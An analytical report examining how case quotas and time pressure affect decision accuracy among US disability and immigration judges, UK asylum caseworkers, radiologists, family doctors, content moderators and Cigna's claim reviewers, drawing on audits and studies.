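In a Government Accountability Office survey publicised by NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, 87% of judges said the goal was too high. Judges also said that rushing made them more likely to rule for the claimant. They know the work firsthand, but they also had an interest in getting the goal lowered.

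### An audit of fast and generous judges

In 2014, two congressional committee chairmen asked the Social Security Administration's inspector general to examine judges with both high output and high award rates. The resulting report, *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014), identified 44 of them, about 4% of the total. Each had closed at least 700 cases a year, and awarded benefits in at least 85% of them, in at least two years between 2007 and 2013. Together they had made about 180,000 awards, and one judge had made 10,674 of them.

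The auditors drew 275 of these awards at random and thought only 31 were well supported. They couldn't assess another 28 because records were missing. They sent the remaining 216 to the agency's own quality reviewers, who found 88 acceptable. The reviewers would have changed only five of the 216 to refusals, but would have sent 108 back to the judge for a new decision, often because the judge had gathered too little evidence or hadn't properly explained what the claimant could still do.

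The number of false approvals depends on what would have happened to those 108. In an earlier review, about 27% of the awards sent back to these judges had ended in a refusal or dismissal. Using that share, and adding a few for the missing files, the auditors estimated that 38 of the 275 awards (14%) were wrong. Across all 180,000 awards, that would be about 24,900 mistakes costing $2 billion. The auditors assumed that judges would have corrected their own doubtful awards. A different judge deciding the same cases might have refused more of them.

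A random check of awards from fiscal year 2011 gives a better comparison because it included other judges. Reviewers sent back 32% of the 44 judges' sampled awards, compared with 17% for all judges. After judges reconsidered the cases, about 9% of the 44 judges' sampled awards had become refusals or dismissals, compared with 4% overall. The 44 judges' awards were therefore about twice as likely to be wrong, although most still stood after review.

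The audit doesn't show that speed caused the extra mistakes, because the auditors chose judges who were generous as well as fast. Slower judges who were equally generous might have made just as many. The auditors also reviewed only awards, so they couldn't find claims that judges had wrongly denied.

### Fraud at Huntington and tighter oversight

A fraud scheme involving a judge at the Huntington, West Virginia, hearing office prompted the Social Security Administration (SSA) to expand its oversight of hearings. *Agency Actions After the Huntington Fraud Scheme* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2020) examined that response.

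A corrupt judge and a hurried one can show the same pattern in the statistics, with many decisions and a high award rate. The hurried judge makes doubtful awards because she lacks time. The corrupt judge can work fast because he knows his answer before he opens the file, so more time wouldn't improve his decisions. Managers had taken some action against 15 of the 44 judges in the 2014 audit, but much of it was counselling or training, so it would be wrong to treat the whole group as corrupt.

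In fiscal year 2011, the agency carried out its first "focused quality review", on a set of decisions by a Huntington judge. These reviews usually cover 60 to 90 randomly chosen decisions by one judge. The agency also began checking a random sample of awards before paying them, and limited the number of new cases a judge could receive to 1,200 in fiscal year 2012, 960 in 2013 and 840 in 2014.

The number of judges who met the audit's definition of fast and generous fell from 32 in fiscal year 2009 to seven in 2013. The range of award rates also narrowed slightly, from between 8.6% and 99.7% in a 2012 audit (FEDweek, *Audit Finds Wide Range of Performance by ALJs*, 2017) to between 12.7% and 95.7% in the follow-up (The Washington Times, 2017).

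The goal of 500 to 700 decisions stayed the same throughout, so we can't infer the quota's effect from these changes. Eighteen of the 44 judges had left by October 2014. The case limits gave the fastest judges more time per case just when the new reviews gave them a reason to be careful. Because the checks before payment covered only awards, a judge could avoid criticism by refusing doubtful claims, whether or not refusal was right.

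Later figures don't fit a simple link between output and awards. NOSSCR's *Inspector General's Report on Administrative Law Judges* (2023) summarises an audit which found that decisions fell by nearly half between 2018 and 2022, while the number of judges fell by a quarter. The average judge was therefore deciding about a third fewer cases, yet decisions shifted slightly toward awards. If pressure to produce had been driving awards, one would expect a shift toward denials. This is only weak evidence against the union's claim, because the pandemic moved hearings to telephone and video in those years and may have changed which claims reached a judge.

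### Seven hundred cases a year for immigration judges

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone and whether that person qualifies for asylum or other protection. They work for the Justice Department, which can rate their performance.

Under a performance plan from EOIR, the US Justice Department's office for immigration courts, a judge had to complete 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating, and fewer than 560 was rated unsatisfactory. She also had to keep the share of her decisions sent back by higher bodies below 15%, a measure that leaves out mistakes nobody appeals. In addition, she had to meet at least half of a set of time limits. One was to finish 95% of full hearings on the first scheduled date, which gave her a reason to refuse a continuance (a postponement) to someone who needed longer to find a lawyer or documents.

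McHenry (2018), the office's director, told judges that the measures, which took effect in October 2018, would encourage efficient case management while preserving their discretion and due process. The department said that judges already averaged 678 cases a year (The Blaze, *Department of Justice sets new quotas for immigration judges to clear backlog*, 2018). The average judge therefore needed to complete only 3% more cases to meet the quota, but a judge who was completing 500 needed a far larger increase.

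The 700-case requirement meant that judges who had been completing 600 cases a year had to speed up, but those completing 800 didn't. If the slower group began to refuse more asylum claims or continuances after October 2018 and the faster group didn't, the quota would be a likely cause. The performance plan and the published court statistics don't provide this comparison, so they don't isolate the quota's effect on grants, continuances or appeals. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges* records that the department dropped the requirement in October 2021 and lists no later action on it.

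### Faster hearings and fewer grants in 2026

The immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal year 2026, a record, according to EOIR (2026). TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 743 judges who decided asylum cases that year. That is about 1,300 completions per judge, nearly double the 2018 average. The figure is rough because many judges served only part of the year and some completions take very little work.

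The Associated Press' *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes "mega" hearings, in which one judge has more than 50 cases scheduled in a day. Courts held over 1,300 of them in June 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier. At one in Harlingen, Texas, a judge had about 90 cases. More than 20 people didn't appear, and most of the cases she heard took less than five minutes.

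These hearings are mainly preliminary, so the five minutes doesn't measure how long a judge takes to decide an asylum claim. But a judge can order the deportation of anyone who misses one. A judge in Utah with 159 cases had ordered about a dozen absent people deported by noon. Many people now get little more than a month to prepare, down from about six months. Their evidence may not arrive in time, which could lead to wrong refusals even if the judge takes as long as she needs.

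Judges granted asylum in 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026 and denied it in 94.1%. The faster pace may have contributed to the low grant rate, but much else has changed. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to 38% of those employed at the end of 2024. The government hired over 300 permanent judges in fiscal year 2026.

New judges don't account for the whole fall in asylum grants. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them refused a larger share at the end of that period, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. They may have been responding to the pace, to stricter readings of asylum law, to a different mix of applicants or to seeing colleagues dismissed. The decline also began before the recent rush. Under President Biden, the grant rate fell from over 50% to 32%,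 mostly after the department dropped the quota.

Grant rates may also miss the main effect of hurried hearings. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, judges closed more than 150,500 asylum cases and granted 5,086, according to Dawn's *US asylum approval rate falls to lowest in a decade*. Dawn puts the approval rate at 8.8% of cases that ended in a grant or a denial. This implies about 58,000 such cases, so roughly 62% of closed cases ended some other way. If short notice mostly makes people miss hearings or give up their claims, many more people with good claims could lose them without changing the approval rate.

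### Britain's asylum backlog drive

In December 2022, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to clear a "legacy" backlog of more than 92,000 asylum claims by the end of 2023. The Home Office doubled the number of asylum decision makers to 2,500 and aimed to triple their output. Neal (2024) reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that average output rose from four completed interviews or decisions a month to ten. From March 2023, staff had individual targets and a two-hour limit for straightforward interviews.

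Much of the increase came from using a simpler process for easier claims. For five nationalities that nearly always received asylum, staff could grant a claim based on a questionnaire, without a full interview. According to a government statement quoted by EIN, a legal information service, the Home Office made 112,000 asylum decisions in 2023 and left about 4,500 legacy claims undecided.

The total included claims that the Home Office treated as withdrawn, for example because someone missed an interview or returned a questionnaire late. Withdrawals made up 22% of outcomes between June 2022 and the inspection. The Home Office checked the quality of only one withdrawal between January and October 2023. Officials could close a case without deciding whether the person needed protection, as in the American immigration courts.

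The share of sampled decisions that passed the Home Office's internal quality checks fell from 72% in 2022–23 to 52% in 2023–24, according to Asian Lite's *Only half of asylum decisions meet its quality standards* (2024). Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, calculated lower pass rates for the core teams that handle adults' claims and separated faulty decisions from probably wrong ones:

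| Period | Satisfactory | Faulty, but outcome probably right | Failed, outcome usually judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 – March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 – March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

These scores suggest that most faulty decisions had poor reasoning or missing evidence but reached an acceptable result. The last column also includes some serious safeguarding or security failures, even where the outcome may have been right. There are no matching figures from before the drive, so the table can't show whether wrong outcomes became more common.

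The checks may also be too forgiving. In 2025, a specialist Home Office team examined 47 grants and found that 37 (79%) lacked enough evidence and were therefore probably incorrect, compared with 6% or 7% in the routine checks. Tuckett cautions that this was one small exercise, and some of those 37 people may still have been genuine refugees. But the two results are so far apart that the routine scores can't be relied on as a measure of false approvals. Senior caseworkers who reviewed the routine checkers' assessments rated only 38% of them satisfactory.

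The shorter interviews created extra work. In the period covered by a 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit, 2.1% needed a follow-up, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. If a follow-up takes two hours, the later rate adds about 21 minutes to the average claim. More than 80% of decision makers surveyed said two hours wasn't enough for an interview, and inspectors found cases where staff had asked applicants to keep their answers short. The Home Office says it has allowed up to three hours where necessary since November 2024.

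The targets weren't the only possible cause of the drop in quality. In 2023, the Home Office hurriedly hired more than 800 decision makers without testing whether they had the skills for the job, and it split their initial training into parts. Inexperienced staff would probably have made more mistakes even without individual targets. In every month Neal examined, the department also missed its goal of checking 3.5% of decisions, so the scores for the busiest period come from a smaller sample than planned.

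Asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to over 29,000 in 2023–24. By September 2025, almost 70,000 were waiting for a decision, according to Ministry of Justice data reported in the Morning Star. The Home Office was also refusing far more people, so the increase in appeals doesn't mean that a larger share of refusals were wrong. It issued over 15,000 refusals in the last quarter of 2023, three times as many as in the previous quarter, according to IPPR's *Quick decisions on asylum 'could come back to haunt' the Home Office* (2024).

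The UK asylum grant rate fell from 76% in 2022 to 47% in 2024 and 42% in 2025. The Home Office had already granted many of the strongest claims, and the law had changed, so the fall doesn't show that hurried staff had become harsher. Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2024) found that just over half of those waiting at the end of 2023 faced new rules that made it much harder to get legal status.

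A Home Office unit that reviews some appeals before they reach a tribunal provides better evidence of bad refusals. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74% had been wrong or partly flawed. But the unit sees only a limited number of appeals, and Tuckett did not test whether poor-quality decisions were more likely to be overturned on appeal. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that the Home Office had delayed its official quality figures for 2024–25 while it reviewed its methods.

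### Which way did the quotas push?

The disability quota probably led judges to award benefits somewhat more often, because awards took less work than denials and judges said the pressure affected them. This conclusion is much less certain than the one about patent examiners, whom researchers observed under several time budgets. Nobody has compared the same disability judges under different quotas, and the figures from 2018 to 2022 suggest the opposite effect.

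For the 2018 immigration quota, even the direction of the effect is unclear. The quota could have led judges to refuse more claims or fewer postponements. The later collapse in grants can't resolve this, because it happened mostly after the quota had ended and while the government was replacing a large share of the judges.

The British drive very likely made interviews and written decisions worse, although rushed hiring may explain as much of this as the targets do. Its effect on the approval rate is harder to judge, because it led to quick grants for some nationalities but also to withdrawals for people who missed an interview or didn't return a form, and the grant rate leaves out the withdrawals.

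## Do radiologists and other clinicians make more errors when they work faster?

Radiologists probably do make more errors when they hurry, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the studies suggests. An experiment in which radiologists read scans at double speed had only five participants. The largest observational study covered nearly three million scans, but its main comparison would show a link between errors and busy shifts even if radiologists were equally careful on quiet and busy days.

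Errors are easier to check in radiology than in asylum or disability cases, because the scan stays on file and a second radiologist can look at exactly what the first one saw.

### Missed findings and second readers

A radiologist can fail to notice an abnormality, which *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) calls a perception error, or notice it but misjudge what it means, which is an interpretation error. Perception errors seem to be far more common. In *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues (2023) found that perception errors made up 84% of the recorded errors at a large American teaching hospital, where specialists read scans of the brain, spine and neck.

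Researchers usually learn of an error because a second radiologist disagreed with the first. Radiologists call this a discrepancy, and it isn't always an error (*Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*). Some practices have another radiologist read every scan after a preliminary report, while others check a sample. At the teaching hospital in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024), a computer gave radiologists three randomly chosen scans whenever they started a clinical assignment, to review and score on a standard scale called RADPEER. If the score suggested an error, two more specialists or the whole division looked at the scan and agreed on a final score. The hospital also counted errors found when someone later corrected a report.

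The number of errors found depends heavily on how hard people look for them. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), senior doctors checked 993 urgent scans that trainees had reported overnight. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports and found a major discrepancy in 1.8%. The teaching hospital recorded errors in only 0.24% of its scans. Its radiologists were fully qualified, unlike the trainees, but the researchers cite rates of 2% to 6% for major errors in radiology. If the hospital's true rate was in that range, its records contain only 4% to 12% of the errors. A small change in which errors people noticed could then look like a change in how many the radiologists made.

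### Reading at double speed

In 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested the effect of speed directly. They chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, sorted them by difficulty, and determined how long each of five qualified radiologists normally took to report a scan. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast.

The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%). At double speed, they could have produced 120 reports in the time 60 took at normal speed, but with about 32 major misses instead of 6.

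Because the researchers assigned the sets of scans at random, speed is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The same five radiologists wrote all 120 reports, so the reports weren't independent. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Four of the five radiologists missed more at the faster speed, and the fifth missed fewer. If speed made no difference and each radiologist were equally likely to do better or worse, at least four of five would do worse 19% of the time.

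Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a similar complaint from the radiologists Muroff and Berlin, who accept such small studies as pilots but object to applying the results to all radiologists. The experiment also tested a drastic change, so its result gives little idea of what a 10% increase in pace would do. A radiologist who has to halve her usual time may do much worse than a colleague who has always read quickly.

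### Busy shifts have more errors, but also more scans

*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) studied a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Second readers and a quality committee identified 4,294 major discrepancies among 2,922,377 scans, or 0.15%. Shifts with at least one discrepancy averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts.

That gap looks large, but most of it would appear even if every scan carried the same risk. Suppose one radiologist reads 50 scans per shift and another reads 150, and both make errors at the same rate per scan. The second will make three times as many errors. Three-quarters of the shifts with an error will therefore be 150-scan shifts, and the average volume of shifts with an error will be 125, although the average shift has 100 scans. When errors are rare, the general formula is

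average volume of shifts with an error ≈ μ + σ²/μ

where μ is the average volume of all shifts and σ is its standard deviation. Hanna and colleagues report an average of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.2, which gives 121. The 119 they observed is therefore no evidence that radiologists were less accurate on busy shifts.

The 2023 study of the teaching hospital has the same problem. Shifts with an error averaged 46.6 scans, compared with 34.1 for shifts without one. If every scan carried the same risk of error, shifts with an error would still average about 44 scans, which accounts for four-fifths of the gap.

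One comparison in that study avoids the problem because it is between two kinds of error. Perception errors happened on shifts averaging 49.5 scans, and interpretation errors on shifts averaging 43.3. This suggests that busy radiologists become worse especially at noticing things, as one would expect if they stop looking sooner. But the published averages are hard to reconcile. If 84% of errors were perception errors, the overall average should be 48.5, not the published 46.6.

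Hanna and colleagues' finding about long shifts is more convincing. The discrepancies occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If a radiologist read at a steady pace and with constant accuracy through a ten-hour shift, her errors would occur five hours in on average. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainees on long shifts, who had major discrepancies in 2% of their reports from the last two hours and 1% of their earlier reports. These results concern hours worked, and a radiologist can work long hours without reading quickly.

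### Errors per thousand scans

The 2024 study of the teaching hospital accounts for volume by dividing the number of errors by the number of scans read. It covers 643 errors that 16 specialists made between 2014 and 2020.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

Few shifts had more than 90 scans, so the drop in the last row may be due to chance. Shifts with 19 scans or fewer had the lowest rate, at 1.34. The paper describes the highest rate as 226% above the lowest, but its figures give 126%. It also suggests that a limit of 19 scans per shift could cut errors by 57%, though the same figures give 43%.

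The researchers recommend limiting shifts to between 19 and 26 scans, but the data can't support such a precise range. They tried many possible cutoffs and kept those that separated the error rates most clearly, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They also didn't adjust for shift length, which ranged from six to 12 hours, so a radiologist who read 60 scans in a shift may have worked no faster than one who read 30. Differences between individual radiologists probably matter less, since errors hardly clustered by radiologist in the part of the data where the researchers could check.

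The rise in errors also doesn't look much like a speed-accuracy curve. In a nine-hour shift, 19 scans leave 28 minutes for each and 29 scans leave almost 19 minutes. On the usual curve, that difference should reduce accuracy only slightly, but much of the increase in errors came at these lower volumes. Quiet shifts may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of scan or how likely a colleague was to catch an error. But the researchers point out that busy shifts probably included more simple scans. If so, comparing scans of similar difficulty would show a larger effect of volume.

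A third analysis of the same hospital's data, reported by Yee in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, found that the odds of an error were 27% higher with higher shift volume, 69% higher at weekends and 18% higher when the radiologist took longer over a scan. The most likely reason for the link with reading time is that difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong, although the article's headline presents errors as the cause of the longer readings. Comparing fast and slow readings in this hospital's records could therefore wrongly suggest that haste improves accuracy. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the links with volume and reading time held on weekdays but not at weekends.

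These three analyses draw on one database, so they aren't independent confirmations. Studies at other hospitals provide some support. Radiology Business reports that Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found the odds of a miss were nearly three times as high when trainees read during high-volume shifts, and were also higher during busy moments. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that Kasalak and colleagues examined 49 CT errors and found that radiologists' workload on the days of the errors was 21% above their own average. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but a busier day still offers more chances to make an error. If the standard deviation of a radiologist's daily workload were 46% of the average, those extra chances would explain the whole 21% without any increase in the risk per scan.

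### Studies that found little or nothing

Several studies found no clear effect of pace. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital that was presented at a conference. Reporting speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* studied radiographers, who take the images, as they flagged abnormalities for doctors. Their average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between shifts.

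*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists, who wrote 26 reports an hour by day and 20 by night. Senior colleagues corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the night-time ones. This small difference wasn't statistically significant, though it is in the direction one would expect if working faster led to more errors. It could also reflect the 24 hours of rest the hospital gave the juniors before a night shift, or differences between daytime and night-time patients.

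Time of day makes these comparisons harder to interpret. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025), one study of MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels found major discrepancies in 0.15% of daytime readings and 0.23% of overnight ones. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rates were almost the same, at 0.13% and 0.14%. A busy shift that runs through the night could therefore have more errors because of the hour or the mix of scans rather than reading speed.

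Researchers can partly avoid the problem of difficult scans by timing only those that a radiologist calls normal. *Computed tomographic colonography* does this for 4,862 CT examinations of the bowel. A 16% longer reading time on normal cases was associated with a polyp detection rate only 1% higher. The slower radiologists may have been more conscientious, but if the relationship is causal, small changes in pace matter much less than Sokolovskaya and colleagues' result might suggest. Halving the reading time is a much bigger change, so both results could be right.

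### Rare abnormalities are easier to miss

Radiologists can also miss abnormalities because so few images contain one, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America are likely to have cancer. The effect, which researchers tried to reduce in students searching for rare letters, could therefore matter a great deal in screening.

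*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises the standard demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare, a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues. People searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In experiments of this kind, people can look at each display for as long as they like.

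Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening queue of an urban hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the queue only from about 0.3% to 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital.

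The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the second time the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, and point out that nobody could raise the share of cancers in a real clinic to 50% without the radiologists noticing. The laboratory session wasn't leisurely either, since it took about three hours, or less than two minutes per case.

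Searchers may miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or because they give up sooner. If radiologists had only become more reluctant to report cancer, they should also have raised far fewer false alarms. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply a d′, a measure of how well radiologists distinguish cancer from normal cases, of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. Reluctance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the misses, though the estimate is rough because there were only 50 normal cases. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives some support for the idea that searchers give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies suggest that in over a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the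 cancer.

Giving reviewers more time may not stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, perhaps because someone who has already given up can wait without searching. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also produced more false alarms.

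Rare targets can also make speed look more harmful than it is. People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, so quick readings and missed targets will occur together even if nobody has put the reader under pressure. These misses won't be obvious from the total error rate, because radiologists who miss 30% of these rare cancers make only about one such error per 1,000 mammograms.

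### Longer visits and prescribing

A family doctor who sees a patient with a cold can prescribe an antibiotic, which won't cure a virus, or take the time to explain why she won't. Giving patients what they came for is often quicker, just as approving an application was quicker for immigration officers who had to justify a refusal in detail.

*Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023) examined 8.1 million visits to 8,091 American primary care physicians in 2017, using timestamps in electronic records to measure how long each visit lasted. It compared each physician's longer visits with their shorter ones, adjusting for the patient's age, insurance, diagnoses and other characteristics.

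| Type of prescribing | Share of relevant visits | Change for each extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate antibiotic for an upper respiratory infection | 55.7% | −0.11 points |
| Opioid and benzodiazepine together, for a painful condition | 3.4% | −0.01 points |
| Drug that patients aged 65 or over should usually avoid | 1.1% | +0.004 points |

Longer visits had fewer inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions and slightly fewer risky combinations of opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium), but slightly more prescriptions of unsuitable drugs to older patients. With millions of visits, even tiny differences are statistically significant. Ten extra minutes per visit would lower the rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions from 55.7% to 54.6%, and lowering it by ten percentage points would take an extra hour and a half.

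Neprash and colleagues consider the increase among older patients too small to matter clinically. But ten more minutes changes the rates of all three practices by 2% to 4% in relative terms, so it would be inconsistent to take the opioid result seriously and dismiss the one for older patients. The researchers suggest that an extra minute in a visit for a cold is probably spent on the cold, whereas a longer visit with an older patient may cover several other problems. Many of the drugs in the last two groups may also have been refills, and approving a refill is quicker than discussing whether to stop the drug.

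Something other than time pressure may explain the antibiotic result. Physicians decided how long to spend, and writing a prescription may have ended some visits sooner. In a longer visit, a physician may also record a different diagnosis, which can exclude the visit from the comparison or make the antibiotic count as appropriate.

The scheduled appointment length is closer to a time budget, since the practice usually sets it in advance, but physicians didn't follow it closely. After adjusting for differences between patients, visits scheduled for 30 minutes lasted only four minutes longer than those scheduled for ten. Booking longer appointments for colds might therefore add very little time with each patient, and the study gives little reason to expect that it would greatly reduce antibiotic prescribing.

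## How do time targets affect content moderators and insurance claims reviewers?

Content moderators and insurance claims reviewers have some of the tightest time targets of any reviewers, but there is little public evidence of how these targets affect their accuracy. The most informative accounts come from doctors who reviewed claims for Cigna, a large American health insurer. They said that denying claims was the fastest way to keep up.

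The evidence is thinner than for patents or radiology, mainly because private companies hold the data. Frakes and Wasserman could request patent examiners' grades under freedom of information law, and hospitals keep scans that a second radiologist can read. Platforms and insurers have no duty to share their records, and they often forbid staff to talk. According to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), the contractor Cognizant made its moderators in Tampa, Florida, sign a 14-page non-disclosure agreement. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, lawsuits and former employees, some of whom have grievances.

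### A moderator's day

Chris Gray, who moderated Facebook posts for the contractor CPL, told Vice that moderators started each day with a "game plan" listing how many items they had to review and from which queues. CPL also gave them an average handling time, which varied by type of content but was typically under a minute.

Moderators' daily totals vary widely. Isabella Plunkett, who worked for Covalen, another Facebook contractor, told an Irish parliamentary committee during the pandemic that she reviewed about 100 tickets a day, Newser reports. TikTok expected nine times as many from Álvaro in 2022. But Plunkett worked on high-priority queues that included graphic violence and suicides, so her lower total doesn't mean she had enough time.

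Contractors can also raise output by making moderators spend more of the day reviewing. The Intercept (2020) obtained emails in which Accenture told moderators that its contract with Facebook required 6.3 hours of "production" a day, up from 5.5. At one minute per item, a moderator would review 378 items a day instead of 330. Each item would get as much time as before, so less time per item couldn't explain any drop in accuracy. But moderators would spend 48 more minutes a day looking at material that, for some of them, included child abuse.

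Facebook said it told contractors not to pressure moderators to meet quotas, according to HeraldNet, but moderators said the constant accuracy checks put them under just as much pressure. The journalist Casey Newton found that a handful of errors in a week could get a moderator fired at Cognizant's site in Phoenix. Moderators there earned $28,800 a year, and Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, found that moderators in Nairobi earned as little as $1.50 an hour.

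### What does a 98% accuracy score measure?

Cognizant expected its Tampa moderators to reach 98% accuracy, and many reportedly couldn't. Input reports that Facebook's contractors calculated such scores by auditing a sample of each moderator's decisions every month. The auditors were moderators with above-average scores. A moderator could make only four or five mistakes a month, which Input equates to a 2% failure rate, so the sample must have contained roughly 200 to 250 decisions.

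A sample of that size is too small to judge one person fairly each month. If an auditor checks 250 decisions and allows five mistakes, a moderator who gets exactly 2% of all her decisions wrong will exceed the limit by chance in 38% of months, while a colleague who gets 3% wrong will stay within it in 24% of months. The auditor can also make mistakes. If the auditor misjudges 3% of the sample, a moderator who decided everything correctly will score 97% and miss the target.

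Audits measure only how well moderators follow the platform's guidance, even if the auditor is perfect and the sample is huge. Suppose a post makes a false medical claim, and the guidance tells moderators to leave such claims up unless a fact-checker has rejected them. If no fact-checker has rejected this one, the auditor will count a moderator's decision to leave it up as correct, although the post may hurt someone. The decision also isn't a false approval in the sense used here, because a full review under the same rules would have left the post up too.

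A high score can also hide breaches of the rules. Auditors and moderators may misread the rulebook in the same way, especially because it keeps changing. An unsure moderator also has a reason to choose what she thinks the auditor would choose, even if she reads the rule differently.

Haste probably makes moderators leave up more posts that break the rules. Vice reports that the vast majority of what they see is relatively mundane, so a moderator who has to guess will be right most often if she leaves the post up. Her guessing might not show in her accuracy score, since if only 1% of posts broke the rules, she could meet a 98% target by leaving up every post unread. This is less certain for queues such as Plunkett's, where violations are probably much more common.

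### What can experiments on other people tell us?

The most relevant experiments tested people who weren't professional moderators. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), participants chose which post in each of 15 pairs a moderator should review first. They took an average of 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the last.

The researchers attribute the drop to growing familiarity with the task. An experienced moderator may therefore need much less time than an outsider would guess, so a short handling time alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the researchers measured people's times without varying them, so the results can't show how much accuracy a moderator would lose if her employer gave her less time.

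*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long people could view images in an online classification task. People who could view each image for one second were about as accurate as people with no limit, but the comparison is loose because the two groups came from different datasets. Recognising what a picture shows also takes far less thought than deciding whether a joke breaks a rule on hate speech. The study still shows that a very short time limit can leave accuracy largely unchanged when the task is easy enough.

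Reviewers often see a suggested answer before they decide, and this may matter as much as the time they have. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), online participants made decisions for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen. With or without timers, people who saw an AI system's advice before making their own decision were quicker than people who saw it afterwards, but they also relied on it too much. Extra time may therefore do little to help a reviewer who begins with someone else's answer, as many insurance doctors do.

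### Cigna's 1.2-second refusals

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed how Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or procedure. Software automatically approved doctors' bills that matched the list, and the rest went to Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims.

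Internal records showed that these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches and never saw patients' records, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

Careful reviews would have required many more doctors. Reviewing 300,000 claims at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or two months of work for 78 doctors at 160 hours a month. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created the system, said manual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and inefficient.

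Before PxDx, Cigna dealt with the same shortage of reviewers by paying claims. A normal refusal, with checks by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, often more than the bill. PxDx made refusals almost free, so the default for claims that didn't match its list changed from payment to refusal. In 2014, Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Its managers estimated that adding the test to the list would produce over 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

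Refusals were also unlikely to create much work later. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 890 of the 17,800 refusals would be reviewed again. Cigna doctors could expect most patients to give up or pay, whereas patent examiners can expect applicants to return after a hasty rejection.

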